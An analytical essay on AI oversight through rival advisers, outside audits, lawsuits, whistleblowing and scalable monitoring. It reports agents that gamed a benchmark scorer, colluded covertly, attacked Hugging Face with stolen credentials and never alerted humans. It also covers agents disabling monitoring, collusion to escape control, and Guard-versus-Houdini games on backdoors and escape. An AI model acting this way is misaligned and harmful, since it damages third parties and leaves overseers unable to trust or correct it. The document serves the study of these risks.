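In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), Natalie Collina and colleagues analyze mathematically when competition between several AI advisers will serve a user well, even though no adviser has exactly the user's preferences. Their central condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' preferences, with no negative weights, at least approximately matches the user's. In mathematical terms, the user's preferences must lie in or near the "convex hull" of the advisers' preferences.

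For example, suppose a hospital is choosing between two scanners, X and Y, and scores each out of 100. One adviser shares the hospital's preferences but adds 10 points to X's score. Another subtracts 10 points from it. The average of the two matches the hospital's preferences, so the condition holds. If the second adviser instead adds 30 points to X's score, every weighted average of the two adds between 10 and 30 points, and the condition fails.

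The hospital doesn't need to calculate this average or know what the advisers want. If better information would lead it to a better choice, that choice also raises the weighted average of the advisers' preferences. At least one adviser must then gain from the choice, which gives it a reason to provide the information. Collina and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, if no adviser can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the user does about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned adviser. The condition on the advisers' preferences is easier to meet when the advisers are more diverse.

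The condition also makes collusion harder. If it holds exactly, any secret deal that hurts the hospital would also leave at least one adviser that counts towards the average worse off, and the others would have to compensate that adviser.

However, the condition fails if all the advisers are biased in the same direction, because no weighted average can cancel a bias they all share. AI systems from rival companies might disagree about every product on the market and yet all prefer answers that flatter the user, or all favour looser supervision of AI. This is a serious weakness, because looser supervision is the kind of thing that AI systems with otherwise different aims might agree on.

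### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case of unauthorised cooperation between AI agents took place in July 2026. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, investigate the case on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found in about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and raw chains of thought.

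From 7 July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program by using one specified flaw. An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible by mistake. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They were supposed to be isolated, but some noticed that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. One posted a request for help, and within three hours 53 agents had sent 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

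The agents quickly worked out how to generate the correct answers without solving the tasks. Handing in those answers would have been enough to pass, but the agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. One agent took on coordinating the others and sent out hundreds of assignments.

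The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. Agents hoped to learn more about the scorer from data there. On 10 July one of them found working login credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next day the same agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to help. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been using the message board for several hours.

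Many agents wrote in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. These doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and declined to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed another agent's proposal to email a dataset's owner through a compromised account, because it considered this manipulation of a real person. The other agent accepted the veto.

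None of the agents in the records told a human, and a search found only three to six that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task, while others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, as though the other agents were the right ones to report to.

OpenAI's early warning came from an outage rather than an agent's report. The agents' heavy use of the package store caused the outage on 4 July. The company investigated, paused some tests and switched to a fresh copy of the store, then allowed the experiments to restart on 7 July. The attack wound down after many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. By its own account, OpenAI did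 not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

### Copies of one model are poor rivals

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single unreleased OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. This helps explain why so many agents provided so little protection. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had even a 1% chance of alerting a human, the chance that none would alert one would have been about one in 170,000. The agents' decisions were therefore closely related, or each agent's chance of reporting was far below 1%, or both.

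The incident also suggests that separate identities are not enough to produce rivalry. The agents had their own tasks and chose their own names. To guard against impersonation, at least 19 of them published digital keys that let others verify their messages, a crude version of the identity check that Brin wants. They used the keys to coordinate more reliably. They had also developed rules for holding or vetoing one another's plans, but mostly used them to keep shared projects running smoothly.

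Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the others. One still had a large budget for its task, but the others urged it to end its run early for an experiment that might reveal something about the scorer. It agreed after reasoning that it probably had almost no chance of succeeding. The investigators noticed no agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

The incident was not a fair test of reciprocal accountability, because most of Brin's conditions were missing. Nobody had told the agents to monitor each other, rewarded them for reporting or given them an obvious way to report. One agent's success did not harm the others, so they had little reason to compete. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Copies of a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised no alarm either, but that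 model came from the same company and its copies made up only a small share of the group.

It is still unclear whether a model from a rival company would have behaved differently. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, so the habit is not limited to OpenAI's models. A proper test would place agents from several developers in the same environment, reward some of them for accurate reports, give them a channel to a human, and count how many used it. It would also have to count false reports, since a reward gives agents a reason to make them.

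### An investigation that relied on one of the suspects

The records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of them, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. This was the same model as some of the attackers, and the investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading.

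In one case, an agent did something plainly malicious and deceptive, but the copy of Sol that summarised the episode did not make this clear. The investigators asked a second copy to review the summary, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the action. The investigators saw no evidence that either copy was lying, but both were too lenient, as one would expect if their errors were correlated.

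The investigators could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them, and they were not confident they would have noticed. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its mistakes. Some of their counts are therefore uncertain, including the number of agents that considered telling a human. They could have reduced the problem by having another developer's model reread a sample of the records, but OpenAI would have had to agree to share confidential material with a competitor's system.

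### Bargains at human expense

Critics of Brin's proposal fear that highly capable AI systems would recognize the contest people had set up for them and cooperate instead of competing. Suppose 20 systems could each earn a modest reward by reporting the others, but would all gain much more by working together to escape human control. If they can predict one another's decisions well enough, they may not need to communicate to cooperate. People would struggle to join such a bargain or break it up, because they couldn't predict the systems' decisions as well as the systems could.

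Drexler answers that one defector is enough to ruin the plan. If each of the 20 systems independently had a 10% chance of reporting it, there would be about a 12% chance that none did. If they were copies that always made the same decision, that chance would be 90%. The strength of his answer therefore depends on real differences between the systems, and on the defector believing that people will understand its report, protect it and pay the reward.

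Brin is impatient with people who assume that AI systems will conspire, and suggests that these people are imagining what they would do themselves. This is a fair point about human bias, but it doesn't show that conspiracy is unlikely. He argues more convincingly that very intelligent systems would recognise the benefits of fair competition, which made human civilisation inventive, and would want to preserve it. He also accepts that some will try to cheat.

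Michael Anissimov, whom the Foresight Institute quotes, objected that AI systems might not care about being invited to join a society. Humans evolved to care about belonging over millions of years of living in groups, and an AI system won't care unless somebody builds it to. The Institute's author agreed but thought this made little difference, because the advantages of belonging to a civilisation are so great that joining would be the only rational choice.

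That reply assumes that the civilisation in question includes people, but AI systems might get most of the same advantages from trading and cooperating with each other. Human courts and markets have a similar weakness. Even companies that compete fiercely sometimes form cartels to raise prices, and customers rely on governments to break them up. Reciprocal accountability would need a similar authority outside the competition, with the power to detect and end a cartel of AI systems.

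### Competition as a race

One reader of Brin's blog agreed that AI systems should watch and compete with each other, but warned that this could lead to an arms race, and that competitive games need rules and referees. Brin agreed "at all levels". In his view, politics is how people set the rules that keep competition fair, as they have done for markets and sport.

This concession makes the proposal more realistic but weakens one of the arguments for it. In WIRED, Brin had argued that legislation moves much more slowly than AI, and that rivalry might keep working after regulators could no longer keep up. If the rivalry itself needs rules and referees, somebody has to put them in place before the systems become too capable, and revise the rules when the systems find loopholes.

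His design might also speed up a race between developers. It rewards systems with memory and processing power, which developers are already racing to acquire. Requiring comparable strength also gives any developer whose monitor has fallen behind a justification for catching up. Specialised monitors of the kind Drexler describes would add less to this pressure, at least where misconduct is easy to recognise. For instance, a program that searches an agent's records for stolen passwords doesn't have to be as capable as the agent.

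## Public criticism, law and the power to impose consequences

A program that finds a stolen password in an agent's records protects nobody until someone acts on the finding. Premise 6 of the argument is that findings bring consequences for the company and changes to the model. This often seemed to happen in 2026, when AI companies paused training, cancelled a product and let in more outside evaluators. But the companies took most of these steps voluntarily and could reverse them.

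### Five kinds of consequence

A company whose model misbehaves might face anything from an embarrassing headline to an order to stop selling it.

| Consequence | What happens | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The public learns of a fault | Evaluators, journalists, staff, victims |
| Reputational cost | People trust the company less | Anyone whose opinion the company needs |
| Commercial cost | The company loses sales, investment or staff | Customers, investors, employees |
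| Legal penalty | The company pays money or has to change its practices | Courts and regulators |
| Halt | The company stops training or selling a model | The company, or a court or regulator with the power to order it |

People who can impose one kind of consequence often can't impose another. A journalist who exposes a fault can't fine anyone for it. Customers can switch to a rival, but they need to know which rival is safer, and METR deliberately avoided comparing the four developers in its report. No federal official in the United States has a power designed to halt dangerous AI development, so a quick halt there depends mostly on the company.

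### When auditors named the companies

The best-known evidence that exposure alone can change a product comes from an older and simpler kind of AI. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It named the makers as IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++. The programs made few mistakes with lighter-skinned men but misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women.

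Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. At Microsoft, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5. IBM's shrank from 34.4 to 16.7, which was still large.

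The researchers also tested programs from two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither made any mistakes with lighter-skinned men.

Comparing the companies named in the first audit with Amazon and Kairos doesn't show how much of the difference the audit caused. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so nobody knows how much they had improved by 2018. If Amazon's error rate had started at about 49%, it would have fallen as far as IBM's did without anyone naming the company. The researchers also hadn't chosen at random which companies to name. Kairos had read the first audit and responded to it publicly, so it had felt some of the pressure too.

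Other evidence suggests that the audit made a difference. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their new versions, and the biggest improvements were for the group it had highlighted, though that group also had the most errors to remove. The audit probably caused some of the improvement, but the study can't show how much.

A good score on the second test also doesn't prove that the programs had become fair. The auditors had kept their photographs private but had published enough detail for a company to build a similar set and tune its program to it. A 2019 US government study of a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person, found that some programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

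The conditions were also unusually favourable. Outsiders could repeat the test through the companies' ordinary services. Naming several competitors at once gave each a reason to avoid being the last to improve. The companies said that better training data helped, and fixing the problem made their products more accurate overall, which gave them a commercial reason to do it. By contrast, an advanced language model may recognise when it is being tested, and fixing the model may mean delaying a product while competitors sell theirs.

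### Pauses and a cancelled model

A company can withdraw a voluntary commitment, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company might let a less careful one overtake it. But critics who had counted on the pledge had no way to make Anthropic keep it.

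OpenAI and Anthropic both announced pauses in training after the summer's break-ins. On 18 August, about a month after learning that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems, said on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training, and OpenAI paused more work on its most capable models.

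Anthropic therefore paused some training six months after dropping its pledge. The cases aren't equivalent, because the pledge had covered a broader halt. Still, a company evidently doesn't need a written promise to stop when something has plainly gone wrong. A promise is more useful when the danger is still uncertain and stopping is expensive, but that is also when a company is most tempted to rewrite it.

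At the end of September OpenAI also cancelled the release of its flagship GPT-6.1 Astra. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that the company judged the model unreliable and found that it often ignored instructions. OpenAI instead launched GPT-6.1 Sol, an update of a different model, at one-fifth of Astra's price. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, OpenAI said it had introduced a faster system for catching misbehaving agents and stricter safeguards for its engineers' tests.

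### What the timing suggests

OpenAI attributes the cancellation to what it learned about the model, but the timing suggests that public pressure may have mattered too. METR's investigators published their findings on the Hugging Face attack in late August. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said that reading the report was a shock, and resigned days later, warning publicly that AI might wipe out humanity. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed slowing AI development. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes her guess that the signers made up 8 to 10% of staff at the leading AI companies.

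OpenAI released the original Astra on 3 September despite reporting that the model's reasoning was much harder to monitor. By the end of the month, it was unwilling to release the successor. The successor may have been worse, or the company may have become less willing to take a risk it would have accepted in August. Outsiders could better guess which if OpenAI published the test results that led it to cancel the successor, along with results from the same tests for models it had released.

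Timing can also mislead, because a company or legislature may have started acting before the event it seems to be responding to. OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside evaluators on 16 November, the day California sued it. The suit can't have prompted the agreements, because Mikita Balesni had seen evaluators negotiating over access before OpenAI dismissed him about six weeks earlier. Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) traces the bill to a draft published on 4 June, before the attack.

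Coxon's account of why he resigned is better evidence than a sequence of dates. It shows that an outside investigation changed the mind of at least one insider, who then influenced the public far more than the report alone would have.

### The dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak around the start of October. All three had worked on safety and had publicly criticised aspects of AI development. Balesni and Korbak had led the 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

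OpenAI told AFP that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". After the researchers published a letter to the company's safety committees, OpenAI repeated that they had broken clear policies and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

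In his first public account, a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said that OpenAI had told him verbally that he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had done or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed that the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor models.

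A longer Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes a wider dispute in which OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. The technology news site The Information had claimed on 1 September that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. According to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. He denies giving confidential information to The Information.

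OpenAI's security team asked to see the researchers' personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI cited this as a reason for dismissing them. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't its only reason for the dismissals. Balesni says the company had authorised him to discuss a proposal on monitoring with Greenblatt, and that he removed the secrets from it before sharing it. All three deny passing confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

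Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

OpenAI has legitimate reasons to protect its designs, and legal reasons not to discuss former employees in detail. The researchers have an interest in presenting themselves as victims of retaliation. Outsiders can't decide between the accounts without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. But the company could have given the researchers its reasons in writing, and they say it never did.

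Outside oversight may suffer about as much whoever is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. That fear would leave evaluators with fewer people who will speak candidly. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* adds that Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them without the company's advance approval. An engineer who wants to report her manager is unlikely to accept those terms.

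Clear rules would help both sides. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to state exactly how employees may work with outside safety groups, and the company said it strongly agreed with their letter's recommendations. Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced in October, is one example of such a rule. It directs employees to share information with METR except for certain categories, such as model designs, so employees can tell what the exceptions are even if they dislike them.

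### Who counts as a whistleblower

Existing law gives such employees limited help. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers aren't illegal yet. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The coverage protected him better than the law did, but journalists can't cover every case.

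Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and her co-authors describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. A court might need years to decide which account is true.

California's law on advanced AI took effect in January 2026 and includes whistleblower protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text protects employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes many safety researchers, but not an engineer who discovers a danger outside her own job. The law protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, so someone who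 takes a concern to METR may not be protected.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says it would protect current and former employees and contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a security vulnerability or a violation. The bill's definition of a violation includes a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to the public, even if no law forbids the conduct. This would fill the gap that Sayidali and her co-authors describe. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to get the Senate to pass it quickly in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November.

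Even this bill might not have helped the three OpenAI researchers. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling information, and they say they leaked nothing. A court would still have to decide whether the company's stated reason was the real one.

### What courts and regulators add

Unlike voluntary scrutiny, a lawsuit gives outsiders the power to demand evidence and ask a judge to impose a remedy. In its suit of 16 November, California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta as calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

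The fines depend heavily on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of the 80 incidents once, at $2,500 per violation, the total would be $200,000 for each defendant. But California courts have sometimes counted every misled customer as a separate violation, in which case a million customers would mean $2.5 billion.

In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, a court order could matter more than the money. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A judge who ordered this would need someone to check whether the systems worked, and might well choose the kind of people who already evaluate models.

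The drawback is that lawsuits are slow. In 2000, a California county sued makers of lead paint for public nuisance, and other local governments joined the case. It ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. OpenAI may replace its models many times before a court reaches a final decision on the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

At least eight states besides California were already suing OpenAI over harm its chatbot allegedly did to users, according to the Associated Press. Florida sued first, in June, and also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. A chief executive who may have to pay has a stronger reason to ask about safety than one whose company would pay. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices,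 has opened a broad investigation of the AI industry. The FTC can compel a company to hand over documents that evaluators can only request.

The European Union has more direct powers over products. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, examine a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict a model's sale in the EU or withdraw it. The Commission could make a dangerous model less profitable, but a company might still train it and use it internally outside the EU.

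American states have begun to write outside checks on AI into law. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California has passed a law on AI auditors. Congress may replace some of these state laws before they have much effect. Saxena reports that the FRONTIER Act would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. It would also require the largest developers to report incidents and submit to independent review. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". No American official now has that power. Whether replacing state laws with the federal Act would strengthen oversight depends on whether the secretary was willing to use it.

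In September, President Donald Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". But in November the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined the two, so some of those voters may have been thinking about electricity prices rather than the risk of rogue AI. Incoming committee chairs have promised investigations, and they will be able to issue subpoenas once the new Congress meets in January.

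### Promises that nobody can enforce

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading technology companies signed at the end of September, has no legal penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding". It still seems to have had some influence, since ITPro reports that OpenAI cited it when announcing its agreements with outside evaluators.

A voluntary promise can also gain legal force indirectly. California alleges that OpenAI's assurances about safety deceived the public. A regulator might bring a similar case against a company that told customers it followed the accord when it didn't. No court has settled whether such a case would succeed over AI safety commitments, and the risk of being sued could encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic has removed its old pause pledge, so nobody can accuse it of breaking that pledge now.

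### The charge of theatre

Some critics think scrutiny without sanctions is just for show. A company can invite evaluators, publish their findings, express regret and carry on as before. The scrutiny may even make the company look responsible and so help it resist regulation. Some evidence from 2026 supports this view. Altman won praise for promising outsiders employee-like access, but OpenAI then offered them much less, and nobody could penalise it for the difference. When California sued, the company's spokesman cited the technical and independent reports it had published as evidence of good faith.

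Others reply that disclosure makes later sanctions possible. California's complaint drew on OpenAI's own publications, including an October disclosure that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and switched off monitoring. That voluntary report became evidence in court within about six weeks. Similarly, campaigners and politicians cited *Gender Shades* for years, and in June 2020 IBM, Microsoft and Amazon stopped or suspended sales of facial recognition to the police. The protests against racism that summer probably influenced the companies more, but the protesters could point to existing research.

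The reply is convincing but incomplete. If companies' disclosures are used as evidence against them, lawyers will advise other companies to disclose less. US aviation regulators faced a similar problem and generally waive penalties for pilots who report their own accidental violations within ten days. A comparable rule for AI would make reporting compulsory, treat prompt reports leniently and punish concealment heavily.

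## Whether oversight keeps pace with capability

Even well-designed incident reporting depends on somebody noticing the incident. Premise 7 of the argument is that monitoring, testing and debate will keep working as AI systems grow more capable. People who doubt this tend to treat four separate objections as one. The overseers may be less able than the system they watch. The system may produce more than they can read, or it may persuade them that nothing is wrong. And some theorists think that nobody can monitor an advanced AI system even in principle. An answer to one objection can fail to answer the others. Hiring more reviewers, for example, would help with the volume of output but wouldn't make each reviewer more able.

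### Guards and Houdinis

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measures how a gap in ability affects oversight by having language models play games against one another. In each game, one model plays the Guard, which oversees the other, and its opponent plays the Houdini, which tries to evade that oversight. Each model has separate Guard and Houdini ratings for each game.

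The ratings use the Elo system from chess, which turns the difference between two players' ratings into a probability of winning. If G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time. It wins 24% of the time when rated 200 points lower and 9% when rated 400 points lower.

Engels and colleagues also took a rating of each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They then asked how fast skill at each game rises with general ability. They expected no improvement below some minimum level, then a steady climb, then a plateau where extra general ability no longer helps. In noughts and crosses, for instance, two perfect players always draw, however clever they are. The models followed roughly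 this pattern in a simple counting game. For the oversight games, the forecasts assume that the climb continues without a plateau.

### Chains of overseers

A developer could narrow the gap in steps, using a trusted model to check a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the Guard for a stronger one still, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the probability that the whole process succeeds is the product of the probabilities at each step.

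Suppose the final Houdini is 800 points above the first Guard in general ability, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. Suppose also that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally able Houdini. With a single step, the Guard then has a 9% chance of winning. With two steps, the chance is 50% at each step and 25% overall. With four, it is 76% at each step and 33% overall. With eight, it rises to 85% at each step but falls to 27% overall, because there are more steps at which a Guard can lose.

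If the game gives the overseer no advantage, one step succeeds 1% of the time and two steps succeed 0.8%. A chain of steps therefore helps only when the task already favours the overseer. Developers would also have to repeat the process as new systems arrive. If each round has a 90% chance of success, the chance of getting through seven rounds without a failure is 48%.

The success rates in the table are for a Houdini 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, assuming developers choose the best number of steps.

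| Game | What the Guard has to do | Who gained more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | Guards | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guards | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | Houdinis | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | Guards | 9.4% |

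Debate has the best figure, but a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%. The other figures look alarming compared with the standard American regulators set for aircraft, which is fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours. They are also much less certain than their decimal places suggest, because the researchers extrapolated them from fitted lines to a 400-point gap. The models in the study had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap between any two was 274 points. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025.

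The backdoor game shows how much such a line can mislead. Stronger Houdinis won more often because they were better at writing backdoors that worked, not because their backdoors were harder to detect. Once every model can write working backdoors, Houdinis can no longer improve this way, and the real success rate of oversight could be better than 10%. On the other hand, many of the backdoors were obvious to people, whereas a real attacker could spread one across several files. The scoring also didn't penalise a Guard for raising false alarms about sound code, which would be a serious problem in practice.

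In all four games, the Houdinis misbehaved because the researchers told them to. A model that had developed its own reasons for deceiving people might be more persistent. In Wargames, another language model decided whether the escape had succeeded, which is very different from escaping a real company's computers.

### When checking is easier than producing

The games partly support the usual reply that an overseer doesn't need to be as capable as the system it watches, because checking work is easier than producing it. Guards gained more than Houdinis from extra ability in three of the four games. Even in the backdoor game, the strongest Houdinis beat the weakest Guards only about half the time. Overseers may do quite well if they improve along with the systems they watch, but they do badly if they don't.

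Some tasks also have the plateau that the forecasts leave out. A short, simple program can check every line of a proof written in a formal language, whether the author is a student or a machine far cleverer than any person. Developers can sometimes choose such tasks, for example by requiring a model to supply a formal proof with its program. They can't do this for a research strategy or political advice, because nobody has written down what a correct answer would look like.

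People can also use a weaker model they trust to help check a stronger one they don't. In the 2023 work that inspired the backdoor game, Ryan Greenblatt and others had GPT-3.5 review programs written by GPT-4 and pass the most suspicious ones to people. GPT-3.5 only had to rank the programs well enough for people to spend their limited time on the right ones. This works while the trusted model can still recognise something odd in the stronger model's code, so it postpones the problem of the capability gap instead of removing it.

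### A billion decisions a month

An overseer as clever as the system it monitors could still have far too much to read. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* They made more than a billion decisions that month.

Suppose six people, the number of METR staff in the October arrangement with Anthropic, wanted to read these decisions. Each person would have 5,000 agents to watch. If each reads for six hours on all 21 working days in August and spends one minute on each decision, the team gets through 45,360 decisions, or about one in 22,000 of the billion. Reading them all in that month would take about 132,000 people, or about 22,000 at ten seconds per decision.

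No sensible evaluator would try to read every record, just as financial auditors don't read every receipt. Anthropic has automated most of the reading. One monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or about 21,000 in total. A second system reviews records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts each week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases go to people.

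Human reviewers therefore see only the one flagged transcript in 2,000 that the automated systems select for them. Six people, each reading for 30 hours a week at 20 minutes a transcript, could read 540 a week. That would cover the 50 urgent cases and another 490 chosen at random from the rest of the flagged transcripts. If none of the 490 contained a serious problem, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the share of transcripts with serious problems at about 0.6%, or some 600 a week. Random reading would show whether the automated review was missing a common problem, but it would almost certainly miss a single disastrous transcript.

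Much of the sorting has to be automatic because monitors can raise so many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 out of a billion decisions are seriously harmful. A monitor that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags one harmless decision in a thousand would produce 990 real alarms and about a million false ones. Anthropic's monitor blocks far fewer actions than that. It may be extremely accurate, or Anthropic may have set it to let doubtful actions through, and outsiders can't tell which from the number of blocked actions.

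### Developers who outgrew their reviewers

Ordinary software companies already have this problem. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague usually reviews before they become part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double the number of pull requests each completed. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

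The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. A larger share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment.

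The proportions of changes that developers later reversed or had to fix both stayed flat, which is good evidence against a collapse in quality. But with three times as many changes, there were still about three times as many bad ones. Developers also reverse or fix a change only when somebody notices a fault, so deliberate sabotage might never appear in these figures. The company was unusually keen on AI and gave its staff unlimited use of the tools, so He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound rather than a typical result.

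The evidence is similar in open-source projects, where volunteers do much of the reviewing. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. It also cites a finding that many AI-generated pull requests get no review at all. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined pull requests that people had produced with AI and found that most closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their pull requests approved faster than core members did. Reviewers apparently spend longer on AI-written code when they read it, but they often don't read it.

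AI companies can hire more people for oversight, but their agents' output is also growing quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that staff time on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026. Between September and October, the median researcher's daily use of agents rose 62%, to $2,400 at list prices. Spending on agents is only a rough measure of how much work needs checking, but The Decoder reported that human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

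### Who audits the automated auditors

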